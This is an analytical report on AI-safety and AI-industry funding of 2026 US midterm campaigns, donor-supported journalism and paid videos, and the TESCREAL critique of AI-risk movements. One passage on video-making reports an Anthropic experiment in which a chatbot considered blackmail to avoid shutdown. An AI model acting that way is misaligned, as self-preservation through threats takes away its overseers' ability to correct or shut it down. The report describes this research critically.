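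The table shows each committee's independent expenditures, meaning money it spent for or against candidates without coordinating with them. It combines the figures above with those in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Committee | Network | Spending ($m) | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Democrats) | Leading the Future | 18.5 | AI investors and the Brockmans |
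| American Mission (Republicans) | Leading the Future | 16.3 | AI investors and the Brockmans |
| Building the Future (data centres) | Leading the Future | 2.5 | No donors reported by 30 September |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Democrats) | Public First | 18.5 | Public First Action, 74% |
| Defending Our Values PAC (Republicans) | Public First | 7.9 | Public First Action, 94% |

The industry network's committees spent $37.3 million and Public First's spent $26.4 million. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) put the industry side lower, at $27.9 million on 6 November, using Transformer's tracker. An industry group has objected that Open Philanthropy helps fund Transformer, but anyone can check the tracker against the public filings.

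NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives larger totals: at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First, the latter figure supplied by Public First itself. Part of the difference is money that Public First sent through other organisations. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* describes a similar arrangement in Colorado, in the race of Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored the state's AI law.

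Public First has been less open about its donors than its main opponent, Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First for hiding its donors behind an advocacy group, while Leading the Future named the donors to its super PAC. But Leading the Future is not fully transparent either. It funds Build American AI, an advocacy group that does not have to name its other donors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations, concealing who was making their advertisements (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)).

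Announced sums can also mislead. According to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. That figure covered the whole network, while the group's main committee reported to the FEC that it had received $50.3 million in that period.

Meta funded a separate super PAC to oppose state AI rules. The PAC had spent much less by 22 June, $1.9 million according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

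### The effect on the November results

Leading the Future, the industry network, backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom won, while Public First backed 17, 10 of whom won. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. It also lost some expensive races. Its committees spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

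Public First's record is just as hard to interpret. It spent $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary, so the money could have made the difference. But Democrats won large majorities in November, and many of the candidates Public First supported would have benefited from that anyway.

Analysts mostly doubted that AI money had decided the elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, also thought AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear, although their employer, the Center for AI Safety, had reason to claim a victory. In a poll they cited, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named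 other issues, such as the cost of living.

Both networks concentrated on primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising can introduce an unfamiliar candidate. The Intercept analysed FEC records and found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries by late October, according to a summary by HR NEWS. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

The industry network seems to have lost support because of the campaign against Bores. Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the primary. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the network's main committee reported no new donations between July and September.

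Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear voters more than industry money.

The industry's spending could still succeed, because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. The day after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 seats. Supporters of new rules would then need at least four Republican votes, so the $7.9 million that Public First's Republican committee spent may matter more than its share of the total suggests.

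## Donor-funded journalists, writers and video makers

Donors who worry about AI fund some of the journalism and videos about it, and AI investors pay for messages of their own. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays the salaries of reporters in other organisations' newsrooms and publishes its own outlet, Transformer. Other funders pay people who make videos or post on social media. The funder's degree of control varies greatly between these arrangements.

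| Arrangement | What the payer controls | What the audience is told |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter placed in a newsroom (Tarbell fellows) | Who gets the post; the newsroom assigns and edits the stories | Depends on the newsroom |
| Outlet owned by a funded nonprofit (Transformer) | Whether the outlet has money to continue | The funder's name, in stories about the funder |
| Writer who also evaluates grants | The evaluation work, but not the writing | Whatever the writer discloses |
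| Video maker paid per project | Who gets the money, and the preferred themes | The funder's name, if the creator follows the rules |
| Influencer paid per post | Often the script | An advertising label at best, sometimes with no sponsor named |

Donors do not control what writers such as Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander publish. But these writers evaluate grants for Lightcone Commons, so the organisations they write about may want money that the writers help to direct.

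### Tarbell's fellows

Tarbell, which began in 2022, places early-career reporters in newsrooms for several months. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, The Guardian, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

Coefficient Giving is Tarbell's largest donor. The Future of Life Institute and SFF have each given between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* also lists the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund, Alexander's ACX Grants and several family foundations. Most of the institutional donors therefore come from the network that pays for AI-safety research.

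Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology, and never directs their coverage. According to people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company, the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows (Tani 2025, *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Tarbell can still influence how much newsrooms cover AI. NBC News took on its fellow about a month before announcing major layoffs, and a newsroom in that position may accept a free AI reporter when it would not have hired one.

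The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has more say over subjects when it pays for individual stories. Its *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* offers established journalists $1,000 to $15,000 to report on harms from advanced models, the inner workings of AI companies, and lobbying over AI policy. A story about AI speeding up drug discovery would be hard to fit under that description. Creative Writing News lists outside journalists among the judges, including Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer and Sharon Weinberger of The Wall Street Journal. Outside judges make favouritism less likely, but they choose among proposals on subjects that Tarbell has set.

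### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In October 2025 a Tarbell fellow wrote NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). As part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and they regarded the subpoenas as intimidation. One of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell donor.

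Tani reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about who had paid the reporter, and that NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to comment. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that the company was trying to discredit independent reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's director of communications and a former executive editor of Time, said her organisation had no involvement in coverage decisions. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI should have looked at itself instead of looking for a conspiracy.

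OpenAI had a good point about disclosure. The story concerned a group that helped fund the reporter's employer, and readers should have known that from the start. But the complaint does little to undermine the story, because the subpoenas were legal documents and seven organisations could confirm receiving them.

Tani thought editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view on such a large story. He disclosed that his outlet, Semafor, had hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked a leading thinker on media ethics about the fellowships, but that person declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

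### Whether fellows cover AI differently

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It listed stories about deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models, data centres' energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. It also found some favourable stories, including one by a fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported that AI had made a Chinese company's researchers more efficient.

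This is weak evidence that the donors' views affected the coverage. Critics accuse effective altruism of neglecting bias and energy use, so a fellow who writes about those subjects is hardly following the movement's priorities. Reporters who have never heard of Tarbell also write many worrying stories about AI, partly because negative headlines attract more readers, as the Examiner points out. The Examiner did not compare the fellows' stories with those of their colleagues.

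Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of that kind, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could match each fellow's stories with stories about AI by other reporters at the same outlet in the same month, remove the names, and have readers rate the subject, the tone and the choice of sources. Even if the ratings differed, the fellowship might not be the cause, since people who apply to Tarbell may already have been more interested in AI's dangers.

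### Transformer

Transformer, which covers the politics of AI, depends on the donors more than a newsroom with one fellow does, because Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Transformer discloses on its staff page that its editor, Shakeel Hashim, is on Tarbell's leadership team and used to be head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. It also states its starting assumption that AI capable of radically reshaping society may be close and could be dangerous.

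Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars funders from helping to choose stories and from reviewing or influencing them. Reporters must disclose the relationship when they write about a funder or interview one of its employees. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company, and staff may not own shares in individual companies that Transformer covers.

Transformer's policy limits disclosures to romantic and financial relationships. Leaving out friendships is a large exception in a field where so many people know each other, though a rule that covered every friendship would be hard to apply. The policy also does not require Transformer to mention Hashim's old job in an article about effective altruism.

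The rules on funders match a common standard for nonprofit news. The Institute for Nonprofit News lets donors support coverage of a particular topic but gives them no right to review or influence it. AJI, which publishes the news site NOTUS, follows the same standard. Such rules cannot remove the pressure of relying on one main funder, who can stop paying without asking to see a draft.

Two articles show how Transformer treats people close to its funder. The first, from early 2026, was about where the fortunes of Anthropic's employees might go. Transformer disclosed, in brackets beside each name, that Coefficient Giving was its primary funder and that Longview and Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, had given money to Tarbell. The article warned of groupthink and repeated Holly Elmore's accusation against Coefficient. It also described Coefficient's pooled funds as "a tempting opportunity"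 for newly rich effective altruists, which is close to what Coefficient itself tells donors.

The second, Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, mainly criticised Build American AI, Leading the Future's advocacy group, for presenting a mailing list built mostly through paid advertisements as evidence of grassroots support. Transformer also pointed out that Public First Action, on the other side, claimed to be fighting "Big Tech" when the only donor it had disclosed was Anthropic. Public First Action is not on the list of Tarbell's donors, so Transformer's policy did not call for a disclosure.

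These articles show that Transformer will criticise its funder's allies. Its reports on safety groups' hidden election spending are stronger evidence of this, because the allies were their main subject. The articles are weaker evidence that Transformer will criticise Coefficient Giving itself, because Elmore had already made her accusation in public and repeating it was easier than investigating it would have been. Transformer's reporting on Paul Christiano's government post and his wife's job at Coefficient is better evidence. The strongest evidence would be an investigation by Transformer that found something damaging about Coefficient's own grants.

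### Paying for videos

For about a decade, donors spent most of their persuasion money on universities, think tanks and officials, but some have since turned to the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a syndicated Washington Post report, cites research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety. The foundation found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships.

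The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* funds videos, podcasts and newsletters, and favours people who already have an audience and would cover AI safety regularly. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and the institute said on the application form that it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The institute does not publish the size of individual grants.

Since September 2026, the institute has preferred three themes. Growing harms and loss of control are mainly topics, but the third, the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to turn towards "a more pro-human path", also contains a conclusion. A creator who thought that automation would make most people better off could hardly make a sincere video about that theme. Creators must disclose the institute's support in a way that suits the platform.

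Other programmes give creators more freedom over what they conclude. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required them to devote 60% of their output during that time to AI's effects on society, which could include jobs as well as extinction. ControlAI, a British campaign group, sponsored an episode of SciShow, the science channel of the YouTube presenter Hank Green. The episode drew 1.8 million views, compared with a total of just over 8,000 for all the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026. Green nonetheless told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

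Competition for viewers can affect a video more than the donor does. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI-safety channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Such videos often leave out the conditions of the experiments they describe. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) makes this complaint in *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI?", 2026), noting that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately closed off the model's legitimate options.

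### What a minute of attention costs

Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much attention donors get for their money. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, and Abramovitch, one of its regrantors, counted the minutes people spent watching and then adjusted for quality:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the value of the audience, where a randomly chosen person counts as 1. Qf is how well a minute of the video conveys an important message, compared with a minute from Robert Miles, an early AI-safety YouTuber. Qm is how far the message agrees with the funder's values, from −1 to 1. Chen and Abramovitch divided the result by the net cost of the videos, which is the cost of making them, including the creators' time, minus advertising and sponsorship revenue.

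Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. By comparison, Chen and Abramovitch calculated that a dollar spent promoting existing videos on YouTube would buy about eight minutes before quality adjustment, and that a dollar spent paying people the average global wage to watch would buy ten.

Much of Miles's advantage depends on Chen and Abramovitch's judgment about who was watching. They estimated that his videos had cost about $1 million and brought in 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar. According to a comment on their post, they rated his audience at 12, which raises the figure to about 380 if his message gets full marks.

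Some of the data were also wrong. One creator calculated that his short videos should have scored 389 instead of 18, because the estimate had understated his viewing time about tenfold and overstated his costs threefold. Rational Animations, a channel that had received at least $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy, had spent $4.4 million, about a quarter more than first estimated. Commenters on the post pointed out that some podcasts had bought part of their audience through advertising.

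*Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* makes the more basic objection that minutes of viewing are the wrong measure if donors want people to act. Mox nevertheless cited a figure of about 120 minutes per dollar to promote a paid fellowship for 20 video makers.

The last term in the formula, Qm, matters most for independence. If a funder liked a call to pause AI half as much as a call to work in AI safety, a video calling for a pause would get a Qm of 0.5 and need twice the audience to get the same score. The formula is a reasonable way to fund advocacy but would be a bad way to fund journalism, because a video that argued for faster AI development would score below zero however accurate it was.

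### Industry money and the same standard

Supporters of the AI industry also pay for messaging. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI would run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. The group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025.

In spring 2026 WIRED found that Build American AI was also paying influencers. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language account of the investigation, describes two stages. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered $5,000 for each TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. The speaker in the sample script has "just learned" that China is trying hard to overtake the United States, and worries about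 her children's data. One Instagram post, by an influencer with 1.4 million followers, was labelled as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor until someone edited it.

*ICYMI* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, blamed a network it said was funded by OpenAI and Palantir. Both companies denied funding it. The known funding came from people such as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, so the statement confused a company with its executives.

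The evidence for a larger campaign on X is weaker. In November 2026 the Midas Project, an AI-safety watchdog, concluded that more than 80 right-wing influencers had probably taken money to promote articles, many of which defended chip sales to China or attacked "AI doomers". Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* reports that most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, though one named Build American AI. No conclusive evidence connects the campaign to Nvidia. Earlier that year the Midas Project had investigated similar posts against a bill on chip exports and a Florida bill. One participant turned out to be a recruiter for a marketing company, but Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* called this "still not a smoking gun".

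AI-safety groups also look for ordinary people to deliver their message. 虎嗅网 reports that the Future of Life Institute put $8 million into advertisements in key states for the Protect What's Human campaign, and that a public-relations firm working on the campaign was recruiting builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make content. The same article describes a video in which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said a lobbying firm had offered her a large fee to warn that AI would kill everyone. By her account, the firm had already chosen which papers she would cite and how frightened she should look. She said she refused, and that the firm would not tell her who was paying.

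The nonprofit-news standard is a fair test for both sides. Under it, the funder may choose the subject but not the words, and the audience should know who paid. Tarbell and Transformer meet it on editorial control, though NBC's readers learned of the connection late. The accelerator's disclosure rule is sound, but its themes favour one side of the argument, so its videos are better described as sponsored advocacy than as journalism. Build American AI's influencer campaign fails because it supplied a script and, in at least one case, did not adequately disclose the sponsor. A label naming the sponsor would not fully fix this, because an influencer who follows a script in saying she has "just learned" something misleads her followers about how she came to believe it. The offer Hossenfelder described would fail for the same reasons, whoever was behind it.

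Newsrooms also have commercial ties to AI companies. The Washington Post disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI in its report on AI-safety influencers.

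## The TESCREAL argument about utopia and eugenics

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that the people who warn about AI and the people racing to build it belong to one movement, which grew out of eugenics and hopes for a technological utopia. Their criticism focuses on the origins of the funders' ideas, while most critics of AI-risk funding examine who pays whom. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems and founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and historian who spent years in the longtermist community before turning against it.

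Torres and Gebru set out the argument most fully in an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In a public discussion, transcribed by Truthdig as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to save space. While writing the paper, they and Gebru kept having to list every movement that Nick Bostrom and other influential figures had belonged to.

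| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can expand without limit, helped by free markets |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon surpass humans and abruptly transform the world |
| Cosmism | Posthumans and intelligent machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
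| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should apply this to AI above all |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority |

These definitions mostly follow an annotated digest of the paper by Globaia. The argument has five premises:

1. The ideologies descend from Anglo-American eugenics.
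2. They share people, money and ideals.
3. They drive the race to build AGI.
4. That race harms marginalised people now.
5. People who warn of AI doom and people who want to speed AI up belong to one family.

According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres conclude that the movement uses the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

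### Descent from eugenics

Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by influencing who had children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes positive eugenics, which encouraged people with desirable traits to reproduce, from negative eugenics, which discouraged or prevented others from doing so, including by forced sterilisation.

Eugenics and transhumanism are linked through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to an article from the University of Fribourg, Huxley anticipated all the major concerns of today's transhumanists, including those of Max More, who co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics. Eugenicists in the first wave hoped to change the population over many generations,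 while transhumanists hope to change individuals directly, for example with genetic engineering.

The paper quotes Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks, in which he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, in the same catalogue as nuclear war. Bostrom took this eugenicist concern seriously but then set it aside, arguing that IQ scores had been rising and that evolution was too slow to matter before other developments overtook it.

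Even a clear historical link to eugenics does not show what people believe now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", and his follower Karl Pearson also founded much of modern statistics, but few people would conclude that a medical researcher who calculates a correlation is practising eugenics. An earlier version of DAIR's page on the paper links to an article about the shared history of eugenics and statistics.

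Gebru and Torres answer that discriminatory attitudes survived along with the ideas. Besides racist messages from the Extropians' mailing list, they cite Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who wrote that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a way of scoring people by "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV. By her account, someone with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 earned any. People who worked on poverty or climate change scored low, and those who worked on AI scored highest. Her account is good evidence that some staff at a central organisation ranked people partly by intelligence, but it does not establish how common the attitude was. PELTIV also had nothing to do with who should have children, the eugenicists' main concern.

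Defenders of human enhancement say that choice distinguishes it from eugenics. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that eugenics led to cruel state policies and tries to construct an ideology of genetic choice that would prevent a repetition. Torres replied in the Truthdig discussion that this "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. That is plausible, since parents could come under pressure to enhance their children once their neighbours had done so. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres went much further, predicting that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be almost indistinguishable from what the old eugenicists wanted. Grants for testing AI models or buying bed nets seem unlikely to have that effect.

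The claim of descent is weakest for effective altruism, which has other origins. The New Republic's *What Happened to Effective Altruism?* traces it to Peter Singer's time at Oxford in 1971, when he was a vegetarian student campaigning for animals. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, credits development economists with the movement's methods. Years before effective altruism had a name, Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee were using randomised trials to test which anti-poverty programmes worked.

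Torres points out that Singer also co-wrote *Should the Baby Live?* (1985), which defended ending the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people find this position abhorrent, and it is relevant to whether the movement tolerates ableist ideas. But Singer's case for giving to poor countries does not depend on it.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, uses the same method against the critics, tracing their rhetoric about utopia to twentieth-century theological arguments over Christian beliefs about the millennium. Even if that history is accurate, it doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, just as Huxley's career doesn't refute longtermism.

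### Shared people, money and ideals

Bostrom is the best example of the overlap between the seven ideologies. He was active among the Extropians in the 1990s and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. His Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he helped develop longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky was also an active Extropian before starting LessWrong.

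Some of the shared ideas can be traced in print. Crary (2026) notes in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 to refer to threats to humanity's potential to become posthuman. Torres adds that Bostrom gave it a more explicitly utilitarian meaning a year later. Many people now use the term for anything that could kill everyone, and a person can fear that without wanting to become posthuman.

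The paper names several billionaires as funders, including Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports total funding in the tens of billions of dollars. That figure must include fortunes, pledges or investments as well as grants, because the funders Manifund could count gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025. The paper identifies the funders correctly, but their money does not all support one programme. Moskovitz funds bed nets as well as AI research, and MIRI describes Thiel's foundation as a past supporter.

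James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh object to treating the seven ideologies as one. In their 2023 essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", they argued that critics had invented a toxic bundle of ideologies, supposedly promoted by a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They wanted the left to develop its own hopeful vision of technology instead. The essay came out a year before Gebru and Torres's paper, so it responded to their earlier statements. Hughes and Sennesh repeated their criticism on Bungacast's podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), which introduces Sennesh as a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt.

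"Conspiracy" is an unfair word for much of this, because Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's memberships are public and can be explained without a secret plan. But Hughes and Sennesh are right that a few people who belonged to nearly every group cannot represent the thousands who belonged to only one. The groups can also be far apart. In 2026, for example, Ben Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist, publicly accused effective altruists of orchestrating the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

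Gebru has conceded part of the objection. She told the Truthdig audience that the "REAL" part of the acronym need not be transhumanist, but that all seven ideologies involve a utilitarian wish to maximise something. Torres then said that people could be transhumanists, effective altruists or even longtermists without being utilitarians, though utilitarianism had influenced all three groups. So neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is common to all members.

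*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes TESCREAL more cautiously, as a set of "distinct but overlapping communities". Torres has instead come to describe it as more unified. The abstract of their later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, refers to a single "movement" dating from the early 1990s and calls its creed "TESCREALism". The evidence on membership fits the description of overlapping communities much better.

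### The race to build AGI

These communities helped start the race to build AGI. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and co-edited the first book about it, in 2007. Gebru was surprised that he openly wanted to create posthuman beings. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a generally favourable Economist editorial in the Hindustan Times, says that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they thought people who understood the dangers should control the technology. They probably sped up the race by adding competitors.

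Whether the ideologies still drive the race is much less clear. Google, Meta and Alibaba have ordinary commercial reasons to build better models, and American and Chinese officials want to stay ahead of each other. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, Brennan observes that many people working on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies. Globaia's digest also concedes this and limits the claim to the ideas behind the race. But if companies would keep racing without those ideas, refuting longtermism would not slow them down.

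The companies may not be racing towards the same thing. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart write in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI involve "a diverse range of incompatible values and assumptions". *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists Gebru and Torres among several critics who question the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI. The paper also gives researchers' confusion about what AGI is as a reason to drop the goal, and that confusion is a problem whether or not transhumanism has roots in eugenics.

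Adherents who want nobody to build AGI are the hardest to fit into the argument. Yudkowsky belongs to at least three of the seven groups and campaigns for an international halt to AGI development. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety that adopts the TESCREAL thesis, answers that there have been "temporary calls to stop AGI development" but that fear of apocalypse drives members to build AGI first.

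That describes Anthropic well, whose chief executive called for a slowdown in September 2026 while his company continued to develop stronger models. It also fits Yudkowsky's early career, when he wanted to build a superhuman AI himself, but it fits his current work poorly. MIRI has no competing model, and the halt it wants would last until someone knew how to build such systems safely, if anyone ever did.

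### Harm to people alive now

Gebru and Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI produces systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, *Whose Safety?* adds that the humanity these utopias promise to liberate does not include Black people. *Views on AI aren't binary* reports a related explanation, that rich people worry about extinction because it is one of the few ways AI could hurt them, since most other harms would fall on poorer people first.

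AI can be harmful even when its makers have no ambition to build AGI, as Gebru's own best-known research shows. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested narrow commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made errors for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Companies can build biased systems because they are careless or want to save money, without any plan for a posthuman future.

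The same study supports the paper's best argument, which is about engineering and does not depend on any historical link between transhumanism and eugenics. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the error because the task was defined and each answer was right or wrong. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify everything it should do. Evaluators can still test a general model for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but they cannot list every danger in advance.

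People inside the donors' network have reached similar conclusions, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's safety report. The Center for AI Safety's complaint about how Anthropic uses its reputation for safety resembles Gebru and Torres's charge about evading accountability.

Torres also fears that longtermists will sacrifice people alive today for a future utopia. The arithmetic behind this fear is simple. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If they all counted equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁴ would be worth

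10⁵⁸ × 10⁻²⁴ = 10³⁴ lives

That is far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so almost any harm today would look acceptable. Globaia's digest quotes Bostrom as writing that, from this perspective, a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind".

Brennan replies that philosophers in these communities mostly treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that few adherents act on them. Brennan adds that people who support climate policy accept sacrifices now for those not yet born, and that nobody calls them extremists.

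The largest donor's spending is evidence for Brennan's view. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed an additional $3.5 billion to global health for 2027 and 2028, or $1.75 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion for AI in 2026. A donor who followed the arithmetic would have spent almost nothing on malaria. AI companies' leaders may still use the same arithmetic to excuse present harms, which is closer to the paper's concern.

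Brennan's other main argument is that Torres rejects technological progress. Torres has written in favour of slowing or halting innovation, and Brennan asks what would happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That is a fair challenge to Torres's own vision, but Gebru works on technology, and the paper recommends building AI for defined tasks.

### Doomers and accelerationists

In the Truthdig discussion, Torres divided the movement into "doomers", such as Yudkowsky, and accelerationists, such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Both groups imagine people becoming digital, living indefinitely and colonising space. They differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. Truthdig reports that Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

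Brennan agrees that the two sides share assumptions that outsiders can easily miss. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything except elections, free speech and equality before the law. A medieval peasant would need to learn about liberal democracy before he could understand their disagreements. Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the premises of the debate for the beliefs of everyone in it.

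Sharing a vision also does not make the disagreement small. Suppose two people agree that success with AGI would bring a gain G and failure a loss L. Building it is worthwhile only if the probability of failure, p, satisfies

p < G / (G + L)

If the gain and loss are equal, the threshold is a 50% risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2% would build AGI as fast as possible, and someone who puts it at 95% would try to stop everyone from building it, even though both want the same future.

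That disagreement now has large political consequences because Andreessen is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, the network that spent heavily against supporters of stricter AI rules in the 2026 elections.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) finds longtermist ethics on both sides of the AI debate, in OpenAI's mission to help humanity navigate "massive risks" and in Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is "a form of murder". The second example is doubtful because Andreessen was writing about deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which threaten people alive today. If longtermism included any promise of a better future, it would also cover drug companies and climate campaigners.

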